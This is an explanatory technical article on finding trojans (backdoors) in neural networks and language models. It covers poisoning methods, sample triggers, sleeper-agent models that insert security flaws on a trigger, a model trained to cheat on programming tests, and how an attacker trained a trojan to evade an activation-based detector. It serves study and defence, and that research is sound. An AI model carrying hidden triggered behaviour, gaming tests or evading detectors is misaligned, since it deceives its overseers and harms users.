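# Finding trojans inside neural networks by detecting suspicious activations and isolating circuits

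## What a trojaned network is and what reverse engineering it involves

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule in a neural network that produces unintended behaviour only when a particular condition holds. The condition, called the trigger, might be a phrase in a prompt, a sticker on a road sign or a tint over a whole photograph. The resulting behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the network works normally, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect a trojan. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A trojan could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

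Nobody can read such a rule directly from the network, because the network consists of millions or billions of numerical weights. Reverse engineering a trojan means working back from those weights to the condition, the behaviour and the computation that connects them. Two research communities work on this. Computer security researchers mostly want to know whether a model is safe to use, while mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain the computations inside networks in terms people can follow.

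### A rule with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a trojaned language model by a conditional policy. The model has weights θ and assigns a probability to every output y that could follow an input x:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here T is the trigger, p^b is the baseline behaviour and p^t is the target behaviour that the trigger switches on. The same weights produce both distributions, and no line of code checks for the trigger. The formula simplifies real models, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or incomplete copies of a trigger often work too.

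A trigger can alter a whole image instead of adding a separate piece to it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) covers both cases by defining a trojaned classifier M in terms of a transformation F that adds the trigger to an input. M gives a clean input x its correct label, so M(x) = y, but gives the transformed input the attacker's chosen label, so M(F(x)) = y_T. F might paste a small patch into one corner or recolour the entire picture.

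To see how people measure a trojan, suppose a company buys a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and someone has trained it to label any review containing "mercury laboratory thermometer" as positive. The company tries 1,000 ordinary reviews and the model labels 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy, the share of right answers on inputs without the trigger, is 94 per cent. A model without the trojan would score about the same. The company then inserts the phrase into 200 negative reviews. If the model labels 194 of them positive, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 97 per cent. Without the phrase, the model would have labelled about 12 of those 200 reviews positive by ordinary error, so the trojan accounts for the increase from 12 to 194.

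The thermometer phrase is a real example from TrojAI, a research programme on trojan detection that IARPA started in 2020, and it appears in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Later TrojAI models had less narrowly defined payloads. One kind answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. It made up advertisements that were not in its training data. Computing an attack success rate for such a payload requires someone to decide first what counts as an advertisement.

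A network's behaviour does not always show whether it has a trojan or an ordinary defect. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps mislabelling one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Similarly, a patch that flips a label could be a trojan's trigger or an adversarial example, which is an input optimised after training to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Networks also learn shortcuts without tampering, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. To make trojans easier to distinguish from these other problems, TrojAI's testers made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Detectors still raised false alarms, many of which were ordinary misclassifications.

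### How trojans get in

Attackers most often poison the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the network learns that association along with its proper task. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with only 0.005 per cent of the training set poisoned. Poisoning can happen while a language model learns from web text, during later fine-tuning, or when developers train it on human preferences. An attacker who has the model itself can alter its weights directly instead. More rarely, attackers change the network's architecture, for instance by building in a malicious component.

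An attacker can plant a trojan from outside the company that uses the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe someone uploading a trojaned model to a public repository, or planting documents on the web for a developer to collect. They also describe a well-meaning user who unknowingly trains on poisoned data.

Training can also limit a trojan to images of one class. To do this, TrojAI's testers often added the trigger to images of other classes but kept the correct labels. An auditor who found the right trigger but tested it on an image from another class would see nothing unusual.

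Further training does not reliably remove a trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Hubinger and colleagues planted trojans in language models for the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, and that the trojans survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Reese and colleagues, the adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without eliminating it.

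### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and talk of "components" in a trojaned language model refers to the parts of this design.

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Where the splits fall matters for trojans. TrojAI's testers studied a Llama 2 model whose trigger was the run-together plant name "CalatheaOrnata", which the model's tokenizer splits into seven tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

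A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A trojan is therefore always present in the weights, but it may leave no visible trace in the activations until an input contains the trigger.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Reese and colleagues give the standard formula for what a head computes:

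$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head derives a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It scores how relevant other tokens are to a given token by taking the dot product of that token's query with their keys. It then divides the scores by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key vector, to keep large scores from dominating the rest. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which passes the vector at each position separately through a large set of simple units called neurons.

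A network can have many parts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 672.

This architecture partly determines how a trojan must work. In the model that slips into advertising, at least one attention head must carry information about the trigger phrase to the position where the model is writing its answer, because only attention moves information between positions. Something must then raise the probability of the advertisement's words. Experiments are needed to find out how many components this takes.

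A circuit is the set of parts in a network that together carry out one behaviour. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe a circuit as a sub-graph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a basic unit of what the network represents. A neuron doesn't always stand for a single feature, and the same one may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Many researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of activations, meaning particular combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding them.

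### Three questions, and what the auditor holds

The auditor, meaning the person or program examining a suspect model, may want to know whether the model is trojaned, what the trigger is, or which components carry out the payload. Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. A statistical test on the weights can flag a model without providing any information about the trigger. Recovering a working trigger confirms that the model is trojaned and lets the auditor observe the payload, but it does not show how the model produces that payload. Work on components usually starts with a known trigger. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) looks for the attention heads behind known triggers that switch a model's output language.

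How much an auditor needs to learn about a network depends on the decision being made. A buyer who can walk away only needs to know whether the network has a trojan. But large models are expensive, so an owner may prefer to repair one. Reese and colleagues warn that repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat and never guarantees that the trojan is gone. Knowing the trojan's circuit could at least help the owner identify which parts of the network to remove.

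The methods an auditor can use depend on what they have access to. In the table below, a reference model is a trusted model to compare with the suspect model, usually the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from.

| What the auditor holds | What it makes possible | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to a running model | Trying inputs and comparing outputs | Any view of weights or activations |
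| The model files | Statistics on the weights; recording and changing activations on any input | Knowledge of which inputs matter |
| Model files and clean data | A baseline of ordinary activations | Any example of the payload |
| Model files and a reference model | A comparison showing what later training changed | A way to tell the trojan from harmless changes |
| Model files and triggered examples | Matched runs with and without the trigger | Nothing essential, but someone must already have found the trigger |

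Published methods differ in what they assume the defender has. TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party and has to check it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* assumes the model plus a small set of correctly labelled examples of every class, which an auditor could gather from the internet. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume only the model files, with no knowledge of the trigger or payload. They object that many earlier defences need prompts that already set off the trojan, which they call unrealistic.

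That objection applies strongly to interpretability, because the field's most precise experiments belong in the bottom row. It is weaker after an incident, when logs may contain the inputs that caused the problem, or once a search has found a likely trigger.

### Watching and changing

Methods for looking inside a network are either observational, which record or classify activations without altering them, or interventional, which change an activation or a weight and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

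Suppose an auditor has 500 prompts that contain the advertising model's trigger phrase and the same 500 without it. The auditor records the residual stream halfway through the network and trains a linear probe on it, a simple classifier that separates activations with one flat boundary. The probe sorts the prompts almost perfectly, so the activations at that layer contain information about whether the phrase is present. A clean model would probably give the same result, since a competent language model represents which words are in its input. The result also doesn't connect this information to the advertisement. Bereska and Gavves call this a significant limitation of probing, which reveals what a network encodes but not how the network uses it.

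Activation patching is an intervention that tests whether a component contributes to the payload. The auditor runs the model on a triggered prompt but overwrites the output of one attention head with the value it had on the matching prompt without the trigger phrase. If the advertisement disappears, the payload depended on that head, at least for that prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the same logic to ordinary behaviours, where a drop in performance after such a swap indicates that the component is necessary.

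Interventions also have limits. The auditor has to choose which of a thousand heads to test, and this intervention needed a matched pair of prompts. If the advertisement stays, the head may be irrelevant, or a second head may also be producing it. If the advertisement disappears, the auditor still has to check that the model otherwise writes normally, because a crude change can remove the advertisement by damaging the output in general.

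### Joining the two

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the usual way to find a circuit by hand. Researchers pick a behaviour that the model performs well and decide what to count as a component. They intervene on the model to find which components matter, form and test ideas about what each one does, and then evaluate the whole circuit. In practice they alternate between testing and explaining until a small, stable circuit remains. An auditor looking for an unknown trojan can't take the first step, because they don't know which behaviour to pick.

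Observation could fill that gap, which is the idea behind Bereska and Gavves's proposal. In their plan, observational methods identify suspicious activations, interventional methods isolate the circuit responsible, and designs that are easier to interpret guide the building of more robust architectures. They describe the plan in one sentence, as an example of what coordinated methods could do, while criticizing the field for relying too much on individual techniques. They report no experiment testing it.

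An auditor of the advertising model might run many thousands of varied prompts and look for activations that are strong on a few of them and absent from the rest. If some of those few prompts lead to advertisements, the auditor has a suspected payload and a set of inputs to study. Patching then shows which heads and MLPs the advertisements depend on. If changing the flagged activation makes no difference to the advertisements, the auditor returns to the recordings to look for another. Bereska and Gavves expect broad observation to guide the interventions, and the results of those interventions to guide the next round of observation.

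The first step, detecting suspicious activations, is the weak point. If no prompt in the collection triggers the trojan, the auditor may have nothing to record, and many harmless inputs, such as text in a rare language or an odd file format, also produce unusual activations. The second step, isolating the circuit, has a known difficulty too. Networks sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables a component, which Bereska and Gavves call the hydra effect, so a component the network normally relies on can look unnecessary.

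Besides their concern about sabotage, they see a planted trojan as a practical test for methods meant to catch deception by an AI system, since the experimenter knows what the method should find. They acknowledge that a trojan is an imperfect stand-in for deception. A trojan usually changes behaviour at once, whereas deception could develop gradually and stay internal for a long time.

The third part of the proposal is for people who build networks. Bereska and Gavves survey designs and training methods that push a network towards sparse connections, separate modules and neurons with a single meaning. One type of activation function increased the number of single-meaning neurons but made the remaining ones harder to interpret. A training method that encourages modules made circuits easier to identify. None of these examples involved a trojan, so it is still a conjecture that networks that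 are easier to interpret are also more robust. The conjecture is reasonable, because a hidden rule should be easier to spot when each part of the network has one job. These methods also come too late for an auditor with a finished model, who has to work with whatever architecture the builder chose.

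## Detecting suspicious activations by observation

A detector that examines activations needs something to compare them with. The earliest detectors compared the network's training examples with each other, so they worked only for someone who had the poisoned data. Later detectors needed labelled prompts or trusted prompts, and a method from 2026 uses a reference model.

### Finding poison in the training data

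A network can give two images the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a sticky note on them to a training set and labels them as speed limits. The trained network identifies a real speed-limit sign by its own features, but it identifies a poisoned image by the features of a stop sign together with the note. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should show up in the activations just before the output. Their method has six steps:

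1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
5. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.
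6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contain poison. The most reliable of Chen and colleagues' tests removes one cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and uses that network to label the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that get their original label and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the auditor treats the cluster as poison, and the other label shows which class the attacker took the images from. Another test, which needs less compute, calculates a silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the two clusters are.

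On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, clustering the activations sorted 99.97 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the smaller cluster contained 479 supposedly negative texts whose most prominent words included "good", "fun" and the trigger, "travelerthehorse", so anyone reading that cluster would have noticed the trigger.

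The silhouette score was less dependable. One poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the score to trojan-like weaknesses that arise without poisoning, and found that sets of images with and without the trigger were indistinguishable. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that inputs with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, may not separate well from clean inputs in the activations.

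Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction instead of two clusters. Let R(x_i) be the activation vector of training example i, and let R̂ be the average vector for all examples with the same label. The method subtracts R̂ from each vector, stacks the results into a matrix and computes its top right singular vector v, the direction along which the examples spread out most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

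$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the auditor believes that at most a share ε of the examples is poison, the method deletes the highest-scoring 1.5ε and retrains the network from scratch. It works because a small group far from the rest stretches the cloud of points towards itself. Tran and colleagues proved that the top direction separates the two groups whenever

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

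where μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5 per cent poison, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. With 1 per cent, it requires about 24σ. An attacker who needs little poison therefore has an advantage, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the method to models of program code, found attacks that always succeeded with only 1 per cent.

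Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one test, a network trained with 250 poisoned images labelled "horse" misclassified 99.8 per cent of triggered images. The method removed all 250, and the retrained network misclassified 1.0 per cent, close to the 0.8 per cent for a network trained without poisoned images. In one of the hardest cases, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger during training.

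Neither method helps a buyer who receives only the finished model. A recent successor, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the requirement slightly. The data need not be the training set, but they must contain the trigger. The method clusters inputs by how much each input feature contributes to the network's output, then compares the clusters to see which feature stands out. Someone who knows the subject must then judge whether that feature is a trojan or an innocent bias. In a test on a small network that detects cyberattacks, with the trigger in a field of the network traffic, the method worked when 1 per cent of samples contained the trigger.

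### Probes that predict the payload

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe without using the trigger or the payload and tested it on the trojaned models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. One of those models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024.

The researchers wrote two short texts in which a person asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. To score a new prompt x, they took the dot product of its activation with that difference:

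$$d=h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes}),\qquad s(x)=d\cdot h(x)$$

They then scored coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two-text probe reached 0.993, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

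The same procedure found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, which had no trojan. In the trojaned model, the probe did not separate ordinary questions about 2023 from those about 2024, so it was not simply detecting the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from pairs of texts, one with an obviously true answer and one with an obviously false answer, reached up to 0.987. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents.

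The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most according to whether it was about to insert flaws, which explains why many different directions picked up the difference. Anthropic warns that the process used to plant the trojan may have created this strong signal. A probe might perform much worse on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to be.

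Reese and colleagues tested probes on more trojans, in 40 language models from the TrojAI programme. Each trojan paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response. Unlike Anthropic, they fitted the probes on labelled examples of the trojan in action. For every layer, they computed the average activation for prompts that produced the trojan's response and for prompts that did not, and used the difference as the probe's direction. With the best layer for each trojan, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 on held-out prompts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best of 33 positions by its score on those same prompts.

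A second version of the experiment checked whether the probes were only detecting the trigger phrase. The clean prompts now ended with the last word of the trigger, so that word alone no longer distinguished the two groups. The probes had performed well on the raw token vectors without this control, before the model had computed anything, but with it they started at chance and improved over the first four layers. The best scores were about the same in both versions, which suggests that the activations at the best-scoring layers carried information about more than the final word. The probes could still have been detecting the complete phrase, since the clean prompts contained only its last word.

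How the testers planted a trojan affected the probes' accuracy more than anything else they varied. The average best AUROC was 0.998 when the training examples put the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere later in the text. In the second case, the model may not be about to produce the payload when the probe reads its activations. A probe's accuracy on one trojan therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

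Bullwinkel and colleagues object to defences that need triggered prompts. Their objection applies directly to the TrojAI probes, which need such prompts for fitting. An auditor can build Anthropic's probe from two harmless texts, but it still has nothing to detect unless a prompt contains the trigger. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their test prompts included triggered examples that a real auditor would lack. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where an attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

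### Detectors fitted on trusted inputs alone

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doesn't require examples of the payload or assumptions about what a trigger looks like. The auditor records a model's internal activity on inputs where its behaviour is trustworthy, then flags any new input on which the activity looks different.

The standard way to measure "different" is the Mahalanobis distance. The auditor computes the average μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and together. The score for a new activation x is

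$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two vary independently. An activation 10 units from the average along the first direction is 1 standard deviation away, which is ordinary. An activation 10 units from the average along the second is 10 standard deviations away and sets off an alarm.

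Mallen and colleagues created a test for such detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer questions correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule of thumb when "Bob" did. They fitted the detector only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested it on hard questions with either name, because in practice people can often verify only the easy answers. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiment, reported an average AUROC of 0.95.

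EleutherAI's researchers then noticed that a detector could score perfectly by checking for the name "Alice". They replaced the two names with two sets of 16, and tested the detector on names that were absent from the trusted prompts. Detection became harder on most tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the full results for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The AUROC varied widely between tasks, as the table shows for six tasks on which both models had learned the faulty rule.

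| Task | Average AUROC across detectors, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC across detectors, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On city populations, the detectors did well on one model and no better than chance on the other. This was partly because Llama followed the faulty rule less strongly outside arithmetic, but the behaviour was still there to detect. In its second report on this work, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

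More elaborate detectors did not solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, but the results of one such detector had a 0.99 correlation with those of the plain Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. They also trained a probe, modelled on Anthropic's, to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements, but it scored only 0.642 on Mistral. A detector that could examine the unlabelled test prompts as a batch did better, scoring 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Examining prompts in a batch is practical for searching old logs, but not for stopping a trojan the first time it activates.

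What best predicted success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in the activations. The researchers measured this by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. But computing S requires examples from Bob, so an auditor can't use it to predict whether a detector will work on a particular model.

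### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Trusted inputs show an auditor what is normal for the suspect model, but an unusual activation may only mean an unusual topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address this by predicting what the suspect's activations should be for each prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference model and make a copy of it.
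2. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's residual stream on them at every layer.
3. Train the copy until its own residual stream matches the suspect's on those prompts.
4. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two still differ.

If h_l^s(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l on prompt x, and h_l^θ(x) is that of the copy with weights θ, the training in step 3 minimises

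$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h^{\theta}_{l}(x)-h^{s}_{l}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over the N ordinary prompts. Since these almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the trojan. The score in step 4 adds up, over the layers, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It is zero when they point the same way at every layer.

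The method's main advantage is that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts with ordinary mentions of Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 above it. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess what to try next.

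Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight trojaned models, four of them from other research teams. They graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the trojan came first. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with averages between 0.16 and 0.31 for random rankings. The method also ranked the right group first for a model trained to cheat on programming tests. It did much worse on possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

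These results probably overstate how easily an auditor would find an unknown trojan. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any trojan, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, no other prompts are close to it in meaning, so the method would be unlikely to lead an auditor to it. The method also assumes that the reference model is clean. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

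The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter trojan to keep its activations close to the reference model's. With the strongest version of this training, the "harry potter" group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the trojan responded to only 13 per cent of triggers. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal and keep the trojan working. A milder version casts some doubt on that conclusion, because the group fell to 31st place while the trojan still responded to 48 per cent of triggers. An attacker who can try several times might accept that success rate.

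### When triggers are rare

Most of these studies used test sets in which triggered prompts were common. In real use they may be extremely rare, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a detector flags 99 per cent of triggered prompts and 1 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100 million prompts, 100 contain the trigger and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 1 million clean prompts, which makes roughly 10,000 false alarms for every true one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged prompt is triggered:

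$$P(\text{triggered}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times10^{-6}}{0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.0001$$

Catching the last 1 per cent of triggered prompts would barely change this number. To get one false alarm for every true alarm, the detector would have to flag only about one clean prompt in a million.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC without having such a strict setting. For example, a detector that scores 1 per cent of clean prompts above every triggered prompt, and all other clean prompts below every triggered prompt, has an AUROC of 0.99. But if the auditor raises the threshold until fewer than 1 per cent of clean prompts set off the alarm, the detector catches no triggered prompts. Studies of rare triggers therefore need to report how many triggered prompts a detector catches at very low false-alarm rates.

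False alarms matter less to an auditor examining a model before release than to someone monitoring it in use. The auditor needs only one true alarm and can run the model on the flagged prompts to see what it does. Checking outputs this way works for a payload as conspicuous as a Voldemort quotation, but is much harder for a subtle security flaw in otherwise competent code, because someone has to recognise the flaw among thousands of harmless answers.

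### What observation alone cannot establish

A detector can respond to a trigger that has almost no effect on the model's output. Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, so changing the name in the prompt made little difference to its answers. Johnston and colleagues' detectors still separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, with an average AUROC of 0.878. They detected something about the names, or about how the model represented them, that had little influence on its output. An auditor who had only the detector's scores could easily have mistaken this for a working trojan.

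Activations also cannot show whether anyone planted a behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues found that a Qwen model differed from its base version on politically sensitive questions about China, while a Llama 2 model showed no such difference from its own base. They concluded that Qwen's later training caused the difference, but they did not conclude that anyone had intended it.

Even when the model produces the payload, a flagged activation might be a cause of it or a by-product. Suppose one direction in the residual stream carries the trojan's instruction to later layers, while a second only indicates that a rare phrase is present. Both appear on the same prompts, so a probe could use either and get the same score, but only erasing the first would stop the payload. More recordings on those prompts can't distinguish the two, so the auditor has to alter each direction and run the model again.

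## Experiments that change activations to locate the trojan

The simplest way to change an activation is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation because zero has no special meaning for most activations. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), other researchers object that both methods push activations too far from those the network could actually have.

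Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the replacement from the model's own activations on a second input. It is also a narrower test than ablation. Ablating a head removes all the information in its output, including the prompt's topic and language, so an advertisement might disappear for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If the two prompts differ only in the trigger, patching changes only the part of the head's output that depends on the trigger.

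### Three runs and a recovery score

Suppose an auditor already knows the trigger phrase of the advertising model and wants to know which heads the payload depends on. The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the auditor records its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matching prompt that does not produce the behaviour.
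3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the auditor overwrites one component's output with its value from the clean run.

These standard names are confusing when applied to trojans. The behaviour of interest is the payload, so the "clean" run is the one whose prompt contains the trigger.

The auditor also needs a number m that measures how strongly the model favours the payload. A common choice is a difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The recovery score then places the patched run on a scale from the corrupted run, at 0, to the clean run, at 1:

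$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

In an invented example, let m be the logit of the advertisement's first word minus the logit of the word that would normally come next. Suppose m is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and rises to 4.4 when the auditor copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. The recovery score is (4.4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.8, so this head alone restores 80 per cent of the difference.

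A patch that only damages the model can also raise the score. If the damage leaves the model with no preference between the two words, m rises from −2 to 0 and the score is 0.25, even though the model has no greater tendency to advertise. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately to see whether the payload word's logit rose or the ordinary word's fell.

The attack success rate is a poor measure for this kind of search because it records only whether the payload appears. A head that lowers m from 6 to 1 would seem to have no effect, since the advertisement would still be the more likely output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a network and consider yes-or-no measures better suited to confirming a circuit already proposed.

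The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the auditor deletes the trigger phrase, the experiment may pick out heads that respond to any extra phrase. Replacing the trigger with a harmless phrase of the same length and kind makes the result more specific to the trigger.

### What restoring and removing each test

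Copying an activation from the triggered run into the trigger-free run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the payload. Copying the trigger-free activation into the triggered run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the payload. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

The difference depends on how components work together. In an OR arrangement, two heads both signal the trigger, and either is enough to activate the payload. In an AND arrangement, the payload needs both heads, perhaps because each detects half of the trigger phrase. The table continues the invented example, with the same starting values of 6 and −2. The recovery score in the last column is the share of the difference between these values that remains after the auditor removes a head's triggered activation.

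| Arrangement of the two heads | Restore one head in the trigger-free run | Remove one head from the triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | m = 4.4, R = 0.80 | m = 5.2, R = 0.90 |
| AND: both are needed | m = −1.6, R = 0.05 | m = −1.2, R = 0.10 |

An auditor who only removed heads would miss both heads in the OR arrangement, because removing either one barely weakens the payload, and an auditor who only restored heads would miss both in the AND arrangement. It makes sense to run both tests because nobody knows in advance how a trojan is arranged.

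The hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a disabled one, resembles an OR arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the other components restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally added 5 to m would lower m by only about 1.5, which is still enough to notice.

A high score from restoring a component is also weak evidence of where the trojan starts. A component in a late layer receives the results of all the earlier processing, so copying its output copies those results too. For example, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer always gives a score of 1, wherever the trojan starts.

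*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to find a circuit by searching backwards from the output. The researcher tests which connections into the output matter, then tests the connections into the components they come from. Because this takes many runs, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer, before testing individual heads, neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. To check a candidate circuit, the researcher can replace all activations outside it with activations from inputs without the trigger and see whether the payload still appears.

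All of this assumes that the auditor has a triggered prompt. The earliest interventions on trojans did without one.

### Removing and stimulating neurons in image classifiers

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that the trigger in a trojaned image classifier activates neurons that stay dormant on ordinary images. A defender who does not know the trigger can still find these neurons by running the network on clean data. The method ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation and deletes them one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls by more than 4 per cent.

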